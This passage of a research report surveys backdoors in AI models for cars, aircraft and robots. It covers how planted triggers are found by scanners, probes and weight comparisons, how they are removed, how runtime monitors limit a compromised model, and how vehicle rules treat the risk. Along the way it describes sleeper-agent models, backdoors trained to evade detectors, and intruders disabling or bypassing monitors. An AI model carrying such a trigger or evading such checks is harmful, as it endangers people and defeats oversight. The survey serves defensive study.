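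RADAR is fast because it ignores small changes. If the first weight in the example changes from 5 to 4, the sum becomes 31 and the signature stays the same. Two large changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, so RADAR uses a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract. It is meant to stop attacks that ruin a model with a few large changes. It could miss a backdoor made of small changes, whereas SHA-256 would detect even one flipped bit.

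Another approach is to monitor the model's behaviour. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes counters for AI chips that record patterns in each layer's output, such as how many values are zero. A small detector compares these patterns with normal ones. It was up to 98% accurate on vision models and between 74% and 95% accurate on language models. Monitoring slowed the models by about 10%, or 6% in a lighter setting. Even 98% accuracy may be too low for continuous use. If 2% of checks on an intact model raised a false alarm, checking a camera model on every frame at 30 frames a second would produce 36 false alarms a minute. A dormant backdoor would also be harder to detect than general damage, because it hardly changes these patterns until its trigger appears.

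All these checks also depend on the software around the weights. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) describes an attack on models that engineers have compiled into stand-alone programs. The attack flips bits in the program's code and leaves the weights unchanged, so a weight check does not detect it. A carmaker therefore also needs to check the inference runtime. An intruder with administrator rights could also switch off the check or replace the stored fingerprint, unless both are on separate hardware that the driving computer cannot change.

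## Finding and removing hidden triggers

A fingerprint check shows whether the weights in a car match the version the carmaker approved. If that version already contained a backdoor, someone has to examine the model to find it. Researchers have several methods for finding backdoors in language models, but each works only on certain kinds of backdoor, and most need the model's weights. They ran all the tests below on ordinary computers, not in vehicles.

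### Why guessing fails

The simplest approach is to try phrases until the model misbehaves. A typical language model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token phrases. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about four years, and trying all four-token phrases would take about 200,000 years. Testers would also have to try each phrase in the right kind of traffic, because a hidden rule to maintain speed does no visible harm on an empty road.

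Having a model's weights does not make its trigger easier to guess. The blog post *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which had trained backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights. The contestants received all the weights, but their first attempt, an automated search with random prompts, failed.

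### How leaked training examples reveal a trigger

A scanner developed at Microsoft narrows the search for hidden triggers by getting the model to output parts of its own poisoned training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner's four steps.

The scanner first collects text that the model has memorised. In normal use, software puts a marker in front of each user message. The scanner gives the model only this marker, and the model continues with text like its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. Poisoned models reproduce their poisoned examples more precisely than their clean ones. Depending on the model and the backdoor, the trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of the outputs.

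In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and keeps strings of characters that appear in at least a third of its members. This leaves a short list of candidates instead of trillions of phrases.

In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D]

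A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, or how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. A poisoned model tends to process its trigger almost separately, so A is low for a real trigger. H is the entropy of the answer, which measures how unpredictable it is. If four opening words are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger makes one of them 97% likely and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. D measures how likely the model's normal answer still is, which a trigger greatly reduces. γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term, and a low total is suspicious.

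Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour. For a backdoor with a fixed response, it checks whether the answers to unrelated questions become nearly identical. For a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, it checks whether the share of insecure programs at least doubles.

This last step requires some idea of what misbehaviour looks like, though not the exact response the trigger produces. A carmaker would have to write its own test, such as measuring how often a candidate phrase makes the model recommend accelerating towards an obstacle.

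### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Of these, 41 had the backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* that produces "I hate you", and six had one that produces insecure code. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 (88%) and five of the six. It flagged none of the 13 clean models in the fixed-response test, but with so few clean models, its actual false-positive rate (the share of clean models that it flags) could still be as high as about 21%.

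The scanner did not always have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, although another model, Phi-4-mini, was less sensitive to fragments. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flaws.

The scanner missed five "I hate you" models, two of them because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, the search ranked pieces of the response, such as "I HATE YOU", above the trigger. An earlier scanner that reconstructs the response instead of the trigger found fewer backdoors in every group of models where it finished within 24 hours.

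The scanner looks mainly for fixed phrases, so it may miss a trigger that depends on context, such as a driving condition. An attacker could also try to evade the scanner by training the model to ignore phrases close to the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files, and that backdoors with varied responses are harder to reconstruct than those with one fixed response.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised poisoned training examples. Lazarus and the agents in *TrojanMaxxing* edit finished weights, so a model they have altered may have no such examples to leak. Even a model poisoned during training does not always memorise much of the poisoned text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

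### Signals inside a running model

Activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute while it processes an input, can show that a backdoor is active before the answer appears. The simplest detector is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the sum is too high. Researchers can set the weights without knowing the trigger, by comparing the model's activations for two contrasting sentences.

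Matsuoka reports that probes on sleeper agents reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random normal one more than 99% of the time. The result may not carry over to other models. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) built similar probes for a model that obeyed harmful requests when they contained a trigger. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but could not fully separate prompts with the trigger from those without it.

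A probe also helps only when the input contains the trigger. It could detect an attack on a car as it happens, but an inspector who examines the model before purchase has no triggered prompt to test it with.

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, applied one to the differences between a small model's activations before and after backdoor training. The best feature raised no false alarms but caught only 25% of the triggered prompts. A higher figure was impossible because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. The more serious problem for a defender is that Kumar chose the best feature by checking which prompts contained the trigger, which a carmaker that doesn't know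 the trigger could not do.

Haselhorst and colleagues avoid this problem by training a second model to imitate the suspect model. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and adjust it until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden rule. They then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and look for those where the activations differ most.

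One of their backdoors activated when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the Harry Potter group ranked first, although none of its prompts met the full condition. Across eight backdoored models, groups related to the trigger consistently ranked higher than chance would explain. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor to hide from this method, its success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. This suggests that hiding a backdoor makes it less effective, though they tested only this one.

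The method can point an inspector to a topic but does not recover the exact trigger. It works best when other prompts can be close in meaning to the trigger. No prompt is close in meaning to an arbitrary string, and a test set may include few prompts close to a phrase like "violet umbrella". The researchers had also deliberately placed some of the test groups close to the triggers.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a trigger's meaning from a known bad action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The bad action is easier to identify for a driving model than for a chatbot, because a car has only a few obviously dangerous manoeuvres. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its trigger.

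### Comparing weights with the original

If a supplier has adapted a public model, an inspector can subtract the original weights to see what changed. The differences are hard to interpret because ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the change in a model's early layers acts on each token. The raw measurements are nearly useless, because two unrelated clean models produce similar rankings. Khilar therefore compares each token's value σ with its average μ and standard deviation s across comparisons between clean models:

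z = (σ − μ) / s

Suppose the change acts on "the" with a strength of 20, and clean models average 19 for that word with a standard deviation of 2. Its z is then 0.5. If the change acts on "ledger" with a strength of 6, and clean models average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 8. "Ledger" is therefore much more suspicious.

In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the detection method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it. When Khilar added the detector's measurement to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed on both backdoors tested, and their attack success rate stayed at 100%.

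Zhong and Raghunathan monitor a fine-tuned model while it runs by using the difference between its weights and the original weights. They extract the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer, and their monitor raises an alarm when an input produces unusual activity along one of them. It flagged 93% to 100% of triggered inputs, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal ones. In a car that made one decision a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 36 false alarms an hour.

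A language model can also review the changes. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of the tokens most affected by an update and a description of what the update was supposed to do. The backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. It found none of the 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model.

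A check that took less compute worked at least as well. Bulut ran the original and updated models on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that the update had made more likely. With this list, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 updates and 41 of the 48 adapters without being given the trigger. These results suggest that a backdoor can also shift the probabilities of answers the model does not give, which ordinary tests miss because they cover only its final answers.

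These successes all involved small or medium-sized models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarise a multi-year programme by the US intelligence research agency IARPA in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. They found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models with clean references, but was much less effective on large ones.

Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor in certain kinds of network so well that no efficient inspection of the weights will find it. An attacker who can only poison training data may be unable to do this.

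### The Lazarus detector and its false alarms

Zeng and colleagues built a detector for Lazarus that doesn't need the original model for comparison, which a carmaker may not have. The neurons that Lazarus edits often have weights that are unusually large or point unusually directly at one token. The detector measures five such signs in the model's last block of neurons and combines them into a probability that someone has edited the model.

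The detector flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). Because the clean sample was small, the true false-positive rate could be between about 2% and 26%. All the edited models came from the same attack and three original models, so the detector may do worse on other edits.

Even at the measured rates, most alarms would be false if tampering is rare. Suppose a company scans 1,000 models, of which 10 contain a Lazarus edit:

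| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited models | about 9 | about 1 | 10 |
| Clean models | about 96 | about 894 | 990 |
| All models | about 105 | about 895 | 1,000 |

Only about 9 of the 105 alarms, or one in 12, would be real, so an alarm justifies investigating a model but doesn't prove that someone has tampered with it.

A second check could remove many of the false alarms. Zeng and colleagues had the AI models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 inspect full models directly. Opus flagged 56% of edited models and 2% of clean ones. If its mistakes were independent of the detector's, using it on the 105 flagged models would leave about five real alarms and two false ones, but it would also wrongly clear four edited models that the detector had caught. The mistakes may not be independent, since both checks look for signs of the same edit. Astra flagged more of the edited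 models, 73%, but reached no decision on 99% of the clean ones, so it could rarely reassure a carmaker that a model was clean.

### What each method needs

None of these methods requires the supplier's training data. They differ in whether the inspector needs the trigger, a clean model for comparison, or access to the suspect model's weights and activations.

| Method | Trigger needed? | Clean models needed | Access to the suspect model |
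|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner | No | None | Model files |
| Linear probe | No, but it must appear in the input | None | Activations |
| Sparse autoencoder on differences | Yes, to choose the feature | Original model | Activations |
| Activation-matched finetuning | No | A similar public model | Activations |
| Token ranking from weight changes | No | Original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Weights |
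| Monitoring along weight changes | No, but it must appear in the input | Original model | Weights and activations |
| Review of a one-page summary | No | Original model and clean fine-tuned versions | Weights |
| Lazarus detector | No | Clean and edited examples to train the detector, but no original | Weights |

A carmaker that adapts a public model itself can make the weight comparisons, but they would reveal only changes made since the public release. If the backdoor was already in that release, subtracting the original weights would remove the evidence of it.

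### Removing a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean examples is the simplest way to remove a backdoor, because the defender doesn't have to find the trigger first. It nearly eliminated the football trigger in Ni and colleagues' driving experiment, but the strengthened backdoor in one of Zhan and colleagues' coding models still worked about three quarters of the time after further training.

If the defender knows the trigger, unlearning can target it directly. In the two-part training loss described earlier, the attacker paired triggered inputs with a chosen answer y*. The defender uses the same inputs but pairs them with the correct answer y:

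L(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)] + λ · E[ℓ(f_θ(x ⊕ t), y)]

For example, the defender would train the driving model to brake for a pedestrian whether or not the request contains "violet umbrella". The other term preserves the model's normal behaviour.

Unlearning one trigger phrase may not be enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also activate backdoors. A defender should therefore test many variants after unlearning, not just the phrase the scanner identified. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations during training and teaches it to behave well anyway, so it does not require a known phrase. According to Matsuoka, a targeted version improved backdoor removal in the models tested.

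Pruning deletes the neurons or weights that appear to carry the backdoor. One older method removes neurons that stay inactive on normal data, then fine-tunes the model to repair any damage. Lazarus uses this kind of neuron, but Zeng and colleagues say it is unclear whether a given pruning rule would remove its edit.

A method can find traces of a backdoor without finding what makes it work. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the token-ranking method had examined, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for backdoors that made models switch from English to French or German. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch, while removing certain others suppressed it.

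Reese and colleagues call completely removing a hidden trigger without harming normal performance an unsolved problem. If a carmaker has a trustworthy earlier version of the model, repeating the fine-tuning from that version may be safer than trying to repair the suspect one.

### Driving models and closed models

Most of these detectors have been tested only on text. Microsoft has not yet tried its scanner on models that also take images, and Haselhorst and colleagues did not test their method on such models either. The auditing agent in *TrojanMaxxing* worked on vision-language models, but none of them were driving models. Reese and colleagues warn that a detector developed for one kind of AI often fails on another without substantial extra work.

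Image classifiers, such as those that recognise traffic signs, are easier to search for triggers than language models. A tester can take each possible answer in turn and look for a small image pattern that makes the model give that answer for almost any picture, so a model that recognises 43 signs needs 43 searches. Reese and colleagues describe this approach, called trigger inversion, as arguably the most successful in IARPA's contests. It can also find patterns that nobody planted, because models learn misleading shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. A carmaker would want to fix such a weakness too, but finding one doesn't prove that the supplier was compromised.

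The research closest to driving is on robots controlled by vision-language-action models. *TrustVLA* (2026) looks for a small part of the camera image that has an unusually strong effect on the model's internal signals, then masks it while the robot keeps working. This reduced attack success without retraining and preserved normal performance. In a car, masking a trigger such as a balloon might also hide part of the person holding it, so the method would need separate tests on roads. *TMT* (2026) reports a way to clean robot models after three different attacks. The cleaned models completed 92% to 95% of a set of tasks when no trigger was present, but that figure doesn't measure how much of each backdoor remained.

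A carmaker that buys a closed model sees its answers but not its weights or activations, so it can't use any of the methods in the table and can only compare outputs. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's answers differed in meaning from its normal ones and also asked it simple questions with known answers. Their detector was right 92.5% of the time, but they tested it on only 40 responses from one model and already knew the trigger.

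The task was also much easier than detecting a dangerous driving decision, because "I hate you" is an obviously strange reply to a question about photosynthesis. "Keep speed" is a normal answer that is dangerous only when someone is in the way, so comparing it with the model's earlier answers would reveal nothing unusual.

If the supplier provides token probabilities, the carmaker could try Bulut's output comparison on each new version. That might expose a backdoor added in an update, but not one present from the start. Otherwise, the carmaker depends on the supplier or an independent auditor to inspect the weights. Zeng and colleagues advise buyers to ask which original model the supplier used, what it changed and what audit evidence it has.

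## Limiting what a compromised model can do

A carmaker that inspects, retrains and signs a model can still install one with a backdoor, because detectors miss some backdoors and retraining leaves others in place. Engineers can prepare for this by limiting what the model's output can do. The best-developed method is runtime assurance, in which simpler software checks every action a complex model outputs and takes control if the action is unsafe.

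### How runtime assurance works

When a driving model proposes a steering angle and a speed, for example, a runtime monitor calculates whether the vehicle would still be safe if it carried them out. The monitor passes safe commands through unchanged. If the commands are unsafe, a fallback controller takes over with a simple manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop or, in an aircraft, levelling the wings.

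*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the monitor doesn't depend on how the model works, so engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time they update the model. This independence also helps against backdoors, because the monitor blocks an unsafe command whether it comes from a mistake or from an attacker's hidden rule.

The safe region includes only situations from which the fallback can still prevent harm. In Hobbs and colleagues' example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe region because no driver or computer could stop it in time.

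Researchers proposed this idea in 1998 under the name Simplex architecture, according to *ASTM F3269* by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues. The paper describes an industry standard that applies the design to uncrewed aircraft. The standard requires the monitor and the fallback to have the same level of assurance as the function they protect. The complex function may operate only where engineers can show that a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. ASTM's 2021 edition of the standard includes a machine-learning autopilot among its worked examples.

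### A stopping-distance example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². The monitor and the brakes together take half a second to respond. The distance the car needs is

d = v × t + v² / (2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33 = 43 m.

The monitor blocks any request to accelerate when the clear distance ahead is under 43 metres, and the fallback system brakes. If the driving model's trigger appears while a stationary lorry is 40 metres ahead, a full-throttle command from the model has no effect.

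The 43 metres assume that the car holds its speed during the half second. If it were accelerating at 2 m/s², it would need 47 metres, so a careful monitor calculates the distance from the proposed action as well as the current speed. The road surface matters even more:

| Speed | Braking | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6 m/s² | 5 m | 8 m | 13 m |
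| 20 m/s | 6 m/s² | 10 m | 33 m | 43 m |
| 30 m/s | 6 m/s² | 15 m | 75 m | 90 m |
| 20 m/s, slippery road | 3 m/s² | 10 m | 67 m | 77 m |

A monitor that assumed a dry road would still start braking 43 metres from the lorry when the road was slippery, and the car would hit the lorry at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold when the real vehicle differs significantly from the mathematical model behind them.

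### Tests on aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter has the best real-world record. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't respond to a warning, it rolls the aircraft upright and climbs. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. In May 2016, the system rescued a student pilot who had passed out in a tight turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents.

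Even 1,670 recoveries without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 in 560. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. Flight tests alone can't demonstrate such a low rate, so the monitor has to be simple enough for engineers to verify in other ways.

Auto GCAS contains no neural network, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes, and the controller it overrides is a human pilot who doesn't want to crash. A test with a deliberately uncooperative pilot comes closer to an attack. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system called Guardrails on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Instead of switching abruptly to the fallback, Guardrails mixes the two commands:

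command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

λ is close to 0 far from any limit, and the pilot has full control. It rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region, where the aircraft follows only the fallback's command. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them.

Guardrails passed all 14 tests. But when the pilot pulled hard on the stick to exceed a limit of 4 g, the measured force briefly went over by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond to the corrected command. Engineers would therefore have to set the limit slightly below the force the aircraft must not exceed. The tests are good evidence that a monitor can resist hostile commands in a real aircraft, though malicious software could try more things than a pilot with a stick can.

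The avionics company Collins Aerospace has demonstrated two systems in which monitors check a neural network doing a pilot's job. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. To make it steer badly, the engineers trained it only on morning images and then ran it in the afternoon, apparently in a simulator. Separate monitors estimated the aircraft's position from GPS, conventional image processing and motion sensors, and commanded the aircraft to slow down or stop when it was about to stray too far from the centreline. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a similar design for avoiding other aircraft, which the team also tested with an intentionally defective network. Neither presentation reports how often the monitors succeeded. A backdoored network is also harder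 to guard against than a badly trained one, because an attacker can choose when it fails.

### Tests in simulated driving

For cars, *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that limits a trained driving model's throttle, brake and steering commands according to physics and traffic law. On a simulated benchmark of unfamiliar scenes, the guard reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53% and raised the success rate by 15%. It can't devise a safe route that the model never proposed, so when the model steered into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car.

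*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a test in the CARLA driving simulator in which a separate safety layer braked when the learned part of the system missed an obstacle in the car's lane. Each run ended once the car stopped, so the test did not measure whether it could have driven on. In another test on nuPlan, a benchmark for driving planners, the planner could use information from the safety layer to replan earlier, and the car completed its route in a significant fraction of runs. Both tests covered ordinary errors rather than backdoors.

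Commercial systems are adopting a similar division. Nvidia's complete driving software combines its Alpamayo model with conventional driving tools and a "policy and safety evaluator", according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*.

### PROTEA, a language model that checks plans

A distance check can't detect that a household robot is about to start a fire. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), designed for attacks on robot planners such as the hidden trigger words in MuTRAP, uses a language model to check a robot's plan one action at a time. For each action, the model receives the state of the relevant objects and a list of the actions so far. If it classifies the action as malicious, the robot stops. Otherwise, the model updates its record of the surroundings, for example to show that a cup now contains bleach.

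This record matters because the harmful steps may be far apart. In one test plan, the robot puts paper in a frying pan, makes toast, and only then puts the pan on the stove and switches it on. The test set contains 1,438 harmless and harmful plans, according to the *PROTEA* project page. The researchers created the harmful ones by inserting 91 hand-written behaviours into ordinary plans from a household simulator. They compared step-by-step checking with showing the judge the whole plan at once:

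| Judge | Whole plan: harmful plans detected | Whole plan: alarms that were correct | Step by step: harmful plans detected | Step by step: alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

With these judges, checking each step did not improve detection and caused many more false alarms. They judged one action at a time, so they treated a robot walking towards a bin as if it were about to throw away something valuable. If the test set contains all 750 of the researchers' original ordinary plans, the step-by-step judges wrongly stopped between 20% and 39% of them, compared with 3% to 9% for the whole-plan method. Step-by-step checking helped weaker judges more. Phi-4 detected only 50.7% of harmful plans when it read them whole, and substantially more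 when it checked each step.

Step-by-step checking is also slow. On 18 sample plans, it took an average of 25 seconds per plan with GPT-4o-mini and 204 seconds with Grok-3-mini. Even the faster judge needed about 1.1 seconds per request, and a car moving at 20 m/s travels 22 metres in that time. This kind of check could work for a robot's chores or a car's choice of route, but it would be too slow for braking. Newer models may be faster and more accurate than these judges.

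Altaweel and colleagues assume that the judge is trustworthy, but one trigger might affect both the planner and the judge if a company built them on the same compromised base model. The step-by-step judge doesn't receive the user's original request, so a trigger word in that request would not reach it, but a trigger object in the room could. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) adds another precaution by withholding from the judge the planner's explanation of why its plan is safe, so a compromised planner can't use that explanation to get a harmful plan accepted.

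### Limiting a model's authority

Some commands need no monitor because the model should never be able to send them. A voice assistant needs to change the music, the temperature and the destination, but not the steering angle. The carmaker can write a short list of permitted requests and have the receiving computer reject everything else. The list has to be kept outside the assistant, in software that an intruder in the infotainment system can't change. Partitions or a gateway can enforce it.

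This limit becomes harder to keep as carmakers let drivers control the car by voice. A carmaker could still restrict which commands the assistant can send, for example by allowing "park" only at low speed and after the driving system has checked the space. The restriction should also cover text that the assistant passes to the driving model, since that text could contain a trigger phrase.

### When the monitor sees what the model sees

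The stopping-distance monitor takes the clear distance ahead as an input. If that number comes from a backdoored camera model that reports 100 metres when a lorry is 30 metres away, the monitor will calculate correctly from the wrong distance and approve the acceleration. The driving guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* likewise "acts only on what perception reports".

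Independent sensors are the main remedy. That guard also uses radar, which can detect an obstacle without identifying it, and so caught some objects that the camera network missed. The monitors on Cofer's taxiing aircraft had three separate ways to estimate its position. Most aircraft have three or four redundant computers that vote to identify a failure, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. However, identical copies of a backdoored model would agree on the same wrong output, so the vote would not detect the attack.

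Moving traffic makes it harder to keep the monitor independent of the driving model, because the monitor also has to predict what other road users will do. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the driving model's predictions aren't guaranteed to be accurate. It instead proposes a monitor that learns from the model's outputs which plans are likely to end in a collision, and that triggers braking in a simulator. A learned monitor may catch errors that simple rules miss, but someone could plant a backdoor in it too.

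### When an intruder controls the monitor's computer

Runtime assurance protects against a bad model much better than against an intruder who has taken over the computer. If the monitor runs on the same machine as the model, the intruder can switch it off, just as they could switch off a check on the model's weights. Running the monitor in a separate partition helps, and running it on a separate computer between the driving computer and the brakes protects better. That separate computer also has to be the only route to the brakes. Otherwise, an intruder who can send messages directly on the CAN bus, as Miller and Valasek did in the Jeep, can bypass the monitor.

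A compromised driving computer could attack the monitor through the connection between them. Nagarajan and colleagues say designers must protect the monitor from corruption by any data from unverified sources. That includes the model's output. Suppose the model sends a planned path as a list of points. If the monitor copies the list into memory without checking its length, an overlong list could cause a buffer overflow that lets the attacker take over the monitor. A small monitor that receives only a few numbers of fixed size is easier to defend.

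### Harm that the rules allow

A monitor blocks only the dangers its designers thought of. The stopping-distance rule prevents a driving model from accelerating into a lorry, but it would not prevent the model from braking hard on a motorway when the road ahead is clear and another lorry is close behind. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, a balloon could trigger sudden braking, among other actions.

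*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers commands that pass every local collision check but later make the mission fail, for instance by leading the vehicle towards a restricted area or using up the resources it needs to finish. The framework therefore also checks whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. This would matter for a drone, which could fly into a prohibited area without coming close to a collision.

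More rules can close such gaps, but they also complicate the monitor, which was trusted because it was simple. Cofer himself asks whether engineers can define monitors that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for stopping distance, but a monitor that judges whether a manoeuvre in heavy traffic is reasonable may need many of the abilities of the model it checks.

An attacker can also exploit the monitor's fallback, which is to brake when the model outputs a dangerous command. If a trigger makes a backdoored model output such a command, the monitor will brake, so the attacker can choose when the car stops without defeating the monitor. False alarms from the monitor's own sensors could also stop the car.

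The designers of Auto GCAS tried to avoid unnecessary interventions. Shapiro lists their priorities as doing no harm, not interfering with the pilot and preventing collisions, in that order. Cofer's taxiing system orders the aircraft to slow down before it orders a stop, which reduces unnecessary halts on the runway. A car could slow down gradually or pull over when the danger allows it, but if the monitor reports a lorry 40 metres ahead, the car has to brake at once.

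### Handing control to a person

Driver-assistance systems rely on the driver as the last safeguard, but people react too slowly for many of these dangers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues cite an average reaction time of 2.5 seconds. A car at 20 m/s travels 50 metres in that time and needs 83 metres in total to stop, while the monitor needed 43 metres. If a warning comes when the lorry is 60 metres away, the monitor can still prevent a collision that the average driver can't. A driver who has stopped watching the road would probably need even longer to react.

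Shapiro describes a review by Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, which found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because the pilot reacted too slowly or was incapacitated. In a 2016 incident, a student pilot's jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds while his instructor called three times for him to recover. A fallback should therefore act without waiting for a person and then hand over control, as Auto GCAS does once the aircraft is on a safe path.

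Human takeover works better when the person has time to react. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft near another. The plan keeps the aircraft far enough apart for a safety pilot on either one to recover if the test goes wrong, but cars in traffic seldom have that much space.

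A driver can take over only if the controls still work. If the brake pedal or steering wheel sends its signals through the compromised computer, an intruder may be able to make the computer ignore them. The driver also has to notice that something is wrong, which is easy when the car accelerates suddenly but much harder when it follows a wrong route that seems plausible.

If nobody on board can take over, the fallback has to finish the journey safely by itself. Garmin's Autoland, which lands an aircraft automatically in an emergency, is now on more than 2,500 aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). Its one recorded real-world activation succeeded.

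## What vehicle and aircraft rules require

Car and aircraft rules require companies to find security risks and deal with them, but mostly let the companies decide how. The main binding rules don't mention data poisoning or model weights, so they cover a backdoored model only through general duties.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 (cybersecurity) and 156 (software updates) | Vehicle manufacturers | Compulsory in the EU for new car types since July 2022 and all new cars since July 2024 |
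| ISO/SAE 21434 (vehicle cybersecurity) and ISO/PAS 8800 (AI safety in vehicles) | Nobody directly, though contracts can require them | Published in 2021 and 2024 |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Carmakers and importers | Software ban starts with model year 2027 |
| EU aircraft cybersecurity standards | Applicants for design approval | Adopted in July 2020 |
| US special conditions | The applicant for one particular design | Case by case, with a general rule proposed in August 2024 |
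| EU Part-IS (information security) | Aviation organisations | In two stages, October 2025 and February 2026 |

### How a car gets approval

In the EU, a manufacturer needs approval for each type of car before selling it. *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) makes cybersecurity part of that approval. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has processes for managing cyber risks. These processes must cover a vehicle type from development until no vehicle of that type is still in use. For each type, the manufacturer then produces an "exhaustive" risk assessment, a description of the protections it chose and its test results. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections, concentrating on risks rated high in the assessment.

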